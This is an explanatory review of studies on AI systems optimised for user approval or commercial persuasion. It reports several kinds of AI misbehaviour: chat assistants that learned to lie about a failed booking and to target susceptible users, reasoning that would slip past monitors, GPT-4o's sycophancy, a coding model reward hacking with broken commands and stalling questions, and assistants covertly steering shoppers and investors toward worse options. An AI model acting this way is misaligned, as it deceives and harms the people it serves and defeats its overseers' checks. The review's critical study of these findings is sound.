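Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much a recommender changes people's tastes. In their simulation, users with certain tastes were easier to engage because their choices were more predictable. A recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, and a short-sighted one scored 5.71. When the researchers rescored the same recommendations by users' initial tastes, the long-run recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99, so the more engaging system supplied content that its users would originally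 have found worthless.

The researchers found that ordinary training produces a system that shifts people's tastes when doing so is rewarded. They chose a setting where it was rewarded, so they can't say how often this is the case on real platforms.

### Chat assistants that learned whom to target

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) moved from recommenders to chat assistants. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

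The team used four settings. In one, a user wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug use. In another, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four cases. The booking assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, which earned an immediate thumbs-up. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

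At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking help with a habit. The researchers therefore made only 2% of the users seeking such help susceptible. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by clues in the users' backgrounds, which in the main experiment suggested that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also emerged without such a hint.

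This mechanism differs from the one in the news app. Each conversation about habits consisted of a single exchange, so the model couldn't change a user's tastes and benefit later. It learned to recognise and exploit an existing state of mind. When Williams and colleagues trained over horizons of up to ten steps, harm didn't increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training. Their results are therefore good evidence that a chat assistant can learn to exploit θ, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to shape θ over a long relationship.

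The harm was hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a monitor looking for admissions of bad intent would have found few.

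Two remedies had mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on standard tests. Using a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the assistant began steering people away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

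Williams and colleagues found similar harm with models of up to 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), more than three times the size of the first, but their study had no real users. We don't know how many people would reward an assistant for encouraging them to take drugs, though the 2% result suggests that a small number could be enough for a model to learn the behavior.

### GPT-4o and other products trained on approval

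In April 2025, training on user approval appears to have changed how ChatGPT responded to its users. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. An update to GPT-4o that month added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

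OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

Besides adding the new signal, the update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early explanation OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

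The checks before launch failed for a related reason. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. User approval was thus both a reward in training and a test of the result, so a model that had become too good at winning approval was likely to pass.

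The episode is limited evidence because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures isolating the effect of the ratings. The behaviour was also sycophancy, with no sign of steering towards a hidden aim. But the company had little to gain from admitting the mistake, and it said nobody intended the result.

The company took only a few days to correct the change, partly because it was blatant and widespread. If the model had flattered only the most susceptible 2% of users, the company's averages might have looked normal.

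OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with anything people come to regret, such as clicking on misleading headlines, but it would help less with a change like the one in the news app, where the user ends up content with a taste the system gave them.

Other companies have found flaws in similar signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will respond to a message from Meta AI, Meta's assistant, with a "love" reaction. The messages the model scored highest were often emotional, and many were farewells, since people tend to give that reaction when a conversation ends well. The model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The researchers decided that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

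Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, on the behaviour of real users. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But the company warns that reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, is "especially acute" in this kind of training. According to a summary of Cursor's post by the developer news site daily.dev, the model learned to issue broken commands to escape a bad score, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Putting off an edit avoids the risk that it will annoy the user. Neither trick necessarily involves manipulating the user, but both emerged while the company was training on a product in use.

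### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model is rewarded for beating a rival rather than for winning approval. They trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Their instructions asked for persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source.

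The audience was 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two texts about the same product, candidate or story, commented on them and picked one.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains only on the text that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per market, and GPT-4o checked every text for problems.

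Gains in the table are the percentage points by which the trained model's share of choices exceeded 50%. The other rows give the percentage of texts in which GPT-4o found the problem named in that row.

| Market and measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain | – | +0.08 | +0.52 | – | +6.26 | +5.93 |
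| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: gain | – | +2.41 | +3.04 | – | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: gain | – | +5.44 | +7.51 | – | +2.82 | +2.43 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
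| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

In nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, the problem became more common under both training methods. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled with text feedback, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though the posts were chosen more often after training.

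The sales results are weaker than they sound. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose by 14% with text feedback, but only from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the texts three times and found rates of 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% before training, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% afterwards, so two of the three checks found no difference. Qwen's rate rose more, but it won almost no extra customers, so there was little trade-off between honesty and sales.

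The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's 6.26-point sales gain came with a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

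The checks for problems were also crude. GPT-4o counted a text as disinformation if it contained any number that wasn't in the source. This rule caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would miss a false claim without a number and penalise a correct figure from elsewhere. Misrepresentation included describing a watch case as silicone when the listing didn't mention the material. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sampled pitches.

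El and Zou repeated the work with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The audience again chose the trained models more often, and on average misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Misrepresentation and populism rose with both audiences, but the paper's conclusion that competition "consistently erodes alignment" is too strong.

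They also tested one result on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback, and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the 5.93-point gain with simulated buyers, so the simulation predicted human preferences well here. The significance test probably overstates the certainty, because it treated the 925 choices as independent even though each participant made about two dozen of them.

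The participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, so the result shows that the trained pitches were more appealing, but not that deception was the reason. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Even if those pitches had won every choice, they would account for about 1.3 points of the gain. The rest must have come from style, emphasis or exaggeration that GPT-4o didn't count as misrepresentation.

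### From small models to large products

Experiments with small models and simulated buyers can show that a mechanism exists. Harmful behaviour emerged in both Moloch's Bargain and the work by Williams and colleagues although nobody asked for it, and in Moloch's Bargain, El and Zou had asked for the opposite. The experiments do not show how often this happens in large products, because they differ from commercial practice in at least two ways that affect the rate.

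Companies rarely train on a single reward. A commercial assistant also learns from signals for accuracy and safety, which the experimental models mostly lacked during the new training. The GPT-4o episode suggests that these signals act as a check until something weakens them.

The other is that simulated buyers don't come back. They can't discover that the watch case isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. In the formal model, trust is part of θ, but their simulation includes no penalty for losing it. How well such a penalty protects people depends on what they can find out. An office that orders paper every month will notice late deliveries, but someone who buys a sleep programme may never learn whether a cheaper one would have worked as well.

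Size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) told five production models only to get their listings selected more often, and all five came to overstate what the tools could do. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails between trading agents as misaligned and found no relation between misalignment and how capable the models were. In these cases, a competitive goal was enough to produce the behavior without extra training.

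Other results point the other way. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gave eight models the role of an adviser who knows a number and wants the listener to act as if it were higher. Economic theory predicts that such an adviser will be strategically vague. Instead, the models reported the true number plus their own bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it to find the true number. The stronger models could work out the vague strategy exactly when given a hint, so they had the ability but didn't use it unprompted. However, vagueness wouldn't have benefited the adviser in this set-up, and a listener unaware of the bias would have been misled by its full amount.

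A bad incentive does not always change a model quickly. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps of reinforcement learning on the model's own newly generated outputs, though 50 steps is a short run.

### Changing what training rewards

If the problem starts with the reward, the most direct fix is to change the reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) attributes harmful persuasion to underspecification. The reward depends only on how much beliefs changed, not on how the model changed them, so a fabricated statistic that is as persuasive as a good argument gets the same reward.

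*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a fuller objective for sales agents. The agent would earn reward for progress towards a suitable sale and lose reward for misrepresenting its actions. It would also have to meet minimum standards for how well the product fits the customer and how well evidence supports the agent's claims, and stay below a ceiling for harm to the customer. Nobody has yet trained a model on this design. It also depends on measuring misrepresentation reliably, and the booking assistant shows that a check for lies can miss subtler steering.

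Another approach is to add the penalty for deception that simulated buyers leave out. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) gives each AI merchant a star rating that affects its sales over several rounds. The instructions never mention that fabricated claims lower the rating, so the merchant has to learn from its results that honesty benefits it. Counting results over several rounds is meant to discourage deception, much as measuring results over a longer period discourages misleading headlines.

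To discourage slow changes of taste, where no single recommendation is false, the reward would have to include a penalty for changing θ. In the two-day news example, any penalty above 0.1 makes local news the better plan. Over ten days, cultivating the taste for gossip is worth 1.7 clicks, so a one-off penalty would have to be larger than that. The app also can't observe θ directly, because it records only clicks.

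In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues estimated users' tastes from their past choices, then penalised a recommender for moving people away from their initial tastes and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Judged by users' initial tastes, the penalised recommender scored 5.61, compared with −1.24 for one trained without the penalty. The method relies on an assumption about how tastes produce choices, which would be hard to get right for real people. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, a loss that a company selling advertising would have to accept.

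## How far can a shopping assistant move a customer's choice unnoticed?

A company that wants its assistant to favour certain products can add a sentence to the assistant's hidden standing instructions instead of training a bias into it. Several research teams have written such instructions and measured what people then chose. Their experiments show what models can do when told to sell, but not whether assistants now on the market receive similar instructions.

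*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first of these experiments. A shopping assistant built on GPT-4 asked people what they wanted and tried to lead them towards one of two products without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. The effect relative to a neutral assistant is probably about half as large, because the 36% figure compares steering towards one product with steering towards the other. The purchase was also hypothetical, and most real shops offer more than two products.

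### An eBook shop with hidden promotion

Two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came much closer to real shopping. The researchers ran them in January and February 2026 with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks, and registered their predictions and analysis plans in advance. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, drawn from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and expected to receive it.

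The software picked one book in five at random and marked it as sponsored, which meant only that the shop would promote it. No publisher paid for this. Because the selection was random, these books were no better on average than the others, and people who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Participants shopped under one of five conditions:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top.
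- Chat placement: an assistant showed five books per request, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- Active persuasion: the display was the same, but the model's instructions told it to persuade people to pick sponsored books.
- Labelled persuasion: the model also tried to persuade, but participants got a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
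- Concealed persuasion: the instructions told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each participant in the chat conditions got, at random, one of five leading models of the time (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b). The table's figures are percentages, except in the last column, which shows changes in percentage points.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing |
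|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 33.1 | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 26.8 | 10.7 | 3.6 | 30.3 | −3.2 |
| Active persuasion | 61.2 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 37.6 | −5.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 38.7 | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 38.2 | −5.2 |

The share of customers choosing a sponsored book was 4.4 percentage points higher with a chat assistant than with a search page, but the uncertainty range, from −3.9 to 12.7, includes zero. Telling the same assistant to persuade customers raised the share by another 34 points. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from an instruction that customers couldn't see, so two assistants that look identical on screen can differ greatly in how strongly they influence what customers choose.

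That comparison doesn't prove that a chat assistant without a sales target is neutral. The experiment could not detect a model's preference for famous books, because famous books were no more likely than others to be sponsored. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal studied real purchases in a laboratory. They report in ProMarket that AI chatbots directed shoppers to established brands at higher prices, without a clear improvement in quality.

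The sales instruction worked with every model, though perhaps not equally well. Under active persuasion, 47.6% of GPT-5.2's customers chose a sponsored book, compared with 62–68% for the other four models. Under concealment, the share ranged from 28.7% for DeepSeek to 50.6% for Gemini. With only about 80 people per model in each condition, none of these differences between models was statistically reliable.

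### What customers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of the books from their session and ticked the ones they thought the shop had favoured. The detection score is the share of ticked books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. Someone who ticked two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%.

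The score therefore combines whether people noticed bias with whether they could say what it favoured. A simpler measure is the share who noticed any bias, which was 22.3% under active persuasion and 14.6% under concealment. People who noticed bias were usually right about which books it favoured. Under active persuasion, 80% of the books they ticked were sponsored, so the low average score comes mainly from people who noticed nothing.

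Even 14.6% may overstate how many people detected the bias in the concealed version. On the search page, where no model was persuading anyone, 11.7% reported bias, and only 24% of the books they ticked were sponsored, close to what guessing would produce. Some people evidently report bias because the question suggests it, as Carroll and colleagues had warned. The difference between 14.6% and 11.7% could be due to chance, although people who reported bias in the concealed condition identified the sponsored books much more often than those on the search page.

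These rates describe whole groups, so they don't directly show how many people were both steered and unaware. Under active persuasion, the instruction to persuade moved about 34 people in 100 to a sponsored book, and about 22 in 100 noticed bias. Even if all 22 were among the 34, about 12 in 100 were moved without noticing bias. Under concealment, the instruction moved about 14 in 100 and about 15 in 100 reported bias, so everyone it moved could have noticed, though that seems unlikely.

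Concealment also reduced the sponsor's gain in sponsored choices, from 34 points with chat placement to 14. At least with these models and instructions, a company has to trade off sales against concealment.

Participants noticed the steering more often in the earlier experiment by Werner and colleagues, where 61% detected it. An assistant that keeps returning to one of only two products is probably easier to catch than one that recommends from a large catalogue. The assistant still had a significant effect on participants who detected the steering, though a smaller one than on those who didn't.

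### Labels and a warning

Advertising rules often assume that customers can protect themselves once they know someone is trying to sell them something. Salvi and colleagues predicted that a warning and labels would reduce the share of people choosing a sponsored book. The share fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Labels may still help, since the uncertainty range runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, testing the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February. But labels of this kind don't cancel the effect. More than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book, about twice the share under chat placement.

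The detection result is harder to interpret. In the labelled condition, 60% of people said they had noticed no bias, although they had read a warning and been shown the labels. They may have overlooked the labels, or they may have seen them but not considered an openly labelled promotion to be bias, since the survey asked about bias and not about advertising. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people registered that a book was sponsored without connecting this to what the assistant was telling them about it.

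When the labels appeared, the models still praised sponsored books and talked down the others about as much as before, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. In the office example, the manager could read a label disclosing Alder's commission without learning that the assistant had described Birch in one dull sentence and Alder in five lively ones, so she might not know how much bias to correct for.

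### How the models sold the books

To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven tactics. Three AI models checked 1,207 conversations for them, and the researchers counted a tactic as present only when all three agreed. In a test on 75 book descriptions, the results closely matched the judgement of two human readers, though less closely for tactics that are harder to define, such as describing a book in little detail.

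Under active persuasion, the models praised nearly every sponsored book more strongly than the catalogue justified, but rarely did this for other books. They also linked sponsored books to the customer's tastes more often, by 65 percentage points. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

The models also made the alternatives less attractive. They hedged more about other books than about sponsored ones, with a gap of 55 points, for example by adding that "some readers found the pacing slow". They also described other books in less detail, with a gap of 42 points, and might say only that a book was a collection of horror stories. Provably false praise was much rarer, with a gap of 3 points, so a check for false statements would have missed most of this behavior.

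Three tactics were clearly associated with success. After adjustment for the other tactics, the model and the condition, a model that hedged about all the other books and none of the sponsored ones was 20.9 percentage points more likely to get a sponsored book chosen than one that hedged about both equally. The corresponding figures were 18.9 points for thin descriptions and 11.8 for personalising. Strong praise showed no association, but almost every conversation contained it, so there were few conversations without it to compare.

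These associations don't show that the tactics worked, because the models chose their tactics in response to each customer. Suppose a customer asks for a short, comforting novel, and only the sponsored book out of five fits. The model can truthfully say that it suits her and warn that the other four are long and bleak. She picks the sponsored book, as she would have done anyway. Hedging and personalising are then associated with success even if they contributed nothing. Marking books as sponsored at random doesn't solve this, because the models still chose the tactics. To establish a cause, the researchers would have had to assign the tactics to conversations at random.

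*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two experiments with 529 people that randomly varied how an AI system worded its explanations of product recommendations. Every version mentioned the same verified environmental advantage. When the explanation stated the advantage plainly, people chose the sustainable product at about the rate expected by chance. Describing the advantage's good consequences, or saying that other people choose such products, roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the sustainable product. (Doubling the odds would raise a 50% share to 67%.) So wording can change choices even when the underlying fact stays the same. The experiments didn't test hedging or thin descriptions, and the steering served a purpose that many customers would approve of.

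When concealing their persuasion, the models in the eBook shop toned down the tactics associated with success. The gap shrank from 42 points to 8 for thin descriptions, from 65 to 33 for personalising, and from 55 to 38 for hedging. Differences in the eleven tactics statistically account for 57% of the drop in sponsored choices between active and concealed persuasion, though again this association may not be causal.

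### Were the customers worse off?

At the end of the eBook experiment, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the condition, and the differences could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let participants choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion conditions, 3.2 points in the chat placement condition and 1.2 points in the search page condition.

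Salvi and colleagues conclude that people were content with what the assistant had sold them. If it had only pressured them into a choice, they should have been quicker to swap the book for cash than they were. They were also about as confident that the book suited them under active persuasion (3.8 out of 5) as on the search page (3.9). Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it even after learning about the sponsorship.

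But the test may have been too weak to reveal harm. Roughly two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book they had just chosen, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The offer reveals a loss only if the assistant steers someone from a book they value at more than a dollar to one they value at less. The test would miss the harm to someone steered from a book they valued at $4 to one they valued at $2, because they would keep either book. It would also miss the harm to someone steered from a book they valued at 80 cents to one they valued at 20 cents, because they would take the dollar either way.

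Choosing the sponsored book may also have done customers little harm, because the book was a random pick from five that matched their request, all from lists of well-liked books. A real sponsor may pay for promotion because its product costs more or sells badly on its merits.

The 5-point drop after debriefing is also larger than it looks, because most participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the 152 people who had kept their book under active persuasion, 26 (17%) changed their minds and took the money, compared with 10 of 133 (8%) on the search page. Some people evidently minded when they found out, even though the book was the same.

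The contentment reading is correct that the persuasion didn't leave people with books they no longer wanted at all, but the dollar offer couldn't measure whether they would have been happier with another book.

The 61% figure could also be higher or lower in other shops. Participants chose a single free eBook in one session. People may check more carefully before buying a fridge or an insurance policy with their own money, and over many visits they could come to trust or distrust the assistant. The models here promoted products picked at random, but real sponsors could promote each product to the customers most likely to want it, which might work better.

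### When the promoted option is worse

An experiment can show that steering harms people only if the promoted option is clearly worse than the alternative. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such options in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each of their 233 participants worked through either three made-up purchases or three made-up emotional problems. The purchases were a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a choice of online clothes shop, and the emotional problems were low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

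Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget with unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price that locked the buyer into a costly subscription. For emotional problems, the harmful options were avoiding the issue, venting without reflection, and self-blame. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

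All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had access to the participant's personality scores. The first had instructions to give unbiased help. The second had a hidden goal, which gave it 100 points for getting the participant to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

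| | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. Both effects have a Cohen's h (a standard measure of the difference between two proportions) of 0.68, which is medium to large. The abstract gives slightly different rates for purchases (62.3% and 35.8%), but the published effect size matches the table.

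A "harmful shift" includes moving from one harmful option to another, so not everyone counted in those rates had started with the good option. The rate was also 28.3% with the neutral assistant, so people often changed their minds for the worse when nobody was steering them. The fall in beneficial shifts is therefore useful additional evidence. Nearly a third of purchase decisions improved with the neutral assistant, but only about one in twenty did when the assistant had a hidden goal.

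Few participants complained. In the purchase situations, 87% of those who talked to the assistant with a hidden goal but no list of tactics called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral assistant. When asked for their overall impressions, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, rising to 29% when the assistant also had the list of tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. The share who suspected something was probably higher, since nobody asked them directly about hidden motives.

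Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harmful shifts, because adding a list of tactics didn't increase them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by Google DeepMind researchers, supports this only in part. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model with a covert goal, and others to a model also told to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency. A comparison group read cards that were also slanted towards one option.

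In an investment task, both versions of the model changed more people's minds than the cards did and made people more willing to stake a small bonus on their choice. The manipulative tactics added nothing to either effect, though they strengthened the views of people who already leaned toward the option the model was promoting. With food supplements, only the version with manipulative tactics changed more minds than the cards. Neither version made people noticeably more willing to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. So a model that steers American book buyers well may do much worse with another product or in another country.

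In both of these studies, which option was better is partly a matter of judgement. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg removed that doubt in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026). Their participants decided how much to pay into a fund in each of six rounds, up to 100 units, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented share index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value.

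For someone who pays in 100 units, each payment is worth 89.2 units after fees with A (98 × 0.91) and 91.2 with B (94 × 0.97). Any rise or fall in the index multiplies both figures equally, so B always pays more. For payments of 66 units or less, A always pays more. One provider is therefore strictly worse for each person, regardless of their attitude to risk.

Without advice, 64% of people chose the better provider. That share rose to 87% when a chatbot running GPT-5 mini promoted the better provider and fell to 34% when it promoted the worse one. Being able to choose well without advice gave limited protection. Among people who paid in 67 units or more, 88% chose the better provider without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

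Disclosure again made no measurable difference. In one version, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. When this chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35% of investors chose correctly, compared with 34% without the disclosure. But investors didn't know which choice earned the bonus, so they had a reason to be suspicious without knowing which provider the chatbot might favor. The labels in the eBook shop did identify the promoted products, and most people still chose one of them.

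Human advisers on commission could also mislead investors, though less effectively than the chatbot. When ordinary participants promoted the worse provider, 49% of investors still chose correctly. When the promoters were people who said they worked as financial advisers, 38% did, which is close to the chatbot's figure, but that part of the experiment had only 200 investors. The main thing an AI system adds to the old problem of bad financial advice is that one instruction can reach every customer at once.

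The investment decision involved very little money. For someone who paid in the maximum, choosing the worse provider cost about 6 pence on average, and no one's average loss was above about 9 pence. Many people might reasonably trust the chatbot rather than do the arithmetic for such a small sum. Greubel and colleagues point out that small differences in annual fees can add up to a large loss over 30 years of saving. A real investor would therefore have more reason to check the advice, but would also lose more by following it.

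## Do stronger models and longer contact bring more influence?

Each shopping experiment measured a single session with the models available at the time. If influence grows as models become more capable, or as people spend longer with one assistant, those results will soon understate the problem. Most of the evidence on both points comes from political experiments, in which people typically rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a model instructed to argue for one side, then rate the policy again. Like the shopping experiments, these studies show what models can do when told to persuade, not what commercially available products do.

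### From opinions to purchases

Techniques that change people's opinions may not change their actions, such as what they buy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. AI models tried to get participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

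The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Instructions to supply facts and evidence were among the best for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, where they added 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of tactics. A modest correlation could have gone undetected, because there were so few versions and all eight in the second experiment added between 16 and 24 points. Even so, a technique's rank in an opinion study is an unsafe guide to how well it would work in sales.

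People who had disagreed with the petition changed their opinions most, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with it. Shoppers are more like the sympathisers, because they usually already want to buy something when they open the assistant.

Akbulut and colleagues found different results for investments and food supplements. They also found that a model that used manipulative tactics more often did not reliably change more minds. Instructing a model to persuade has worked for books, funds and policies, so that finding is the most likely to carry over to commerce. The size of the effect and the ranking of techniques may not carry over.

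### Bigger models or better training?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the main study of what makes AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 people in the UK each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

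To test whether size matters, they compared models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's main training. They fitted a straight line of the form

effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. Companies finish their models in different ways, which could hide the effect of size, so the researchers also took a set of open models and gave them all the same final training in conversation. The table shows b for each group and what three tenfold steps, a thousandfold increase in compute, would add.

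| Models | Points per tenfold increase (uncertainty range) | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with identical final training | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | 3 × 1.83 = 5.5 |
| All models | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 3 × 1.59 = 4.8 |
| Models finished by their developers | 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) | 3 × 0.32 = 1.0 |

The leading models of the time moved opinion by about 10.6 points. On the all-model estimate, a thousand times as much compute would raise that to about 15.4. That growth is slow, at about half a point per doubling of compute, and the estimate assumes that the straight-line trend continues well beyond the models tested. Among models whose developers did the final training themselves, growth was reliably slower than among the open models, by about 1.4 points per tenfold increase in compute, and there may have been no growth at all. That doesn't prove that compute does less for these models,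 because differences in their final training could be masking its effect.

Changes developers make after a model's main training can affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Based on the trend across all models, a gain that large would take about 160 times as much compute.

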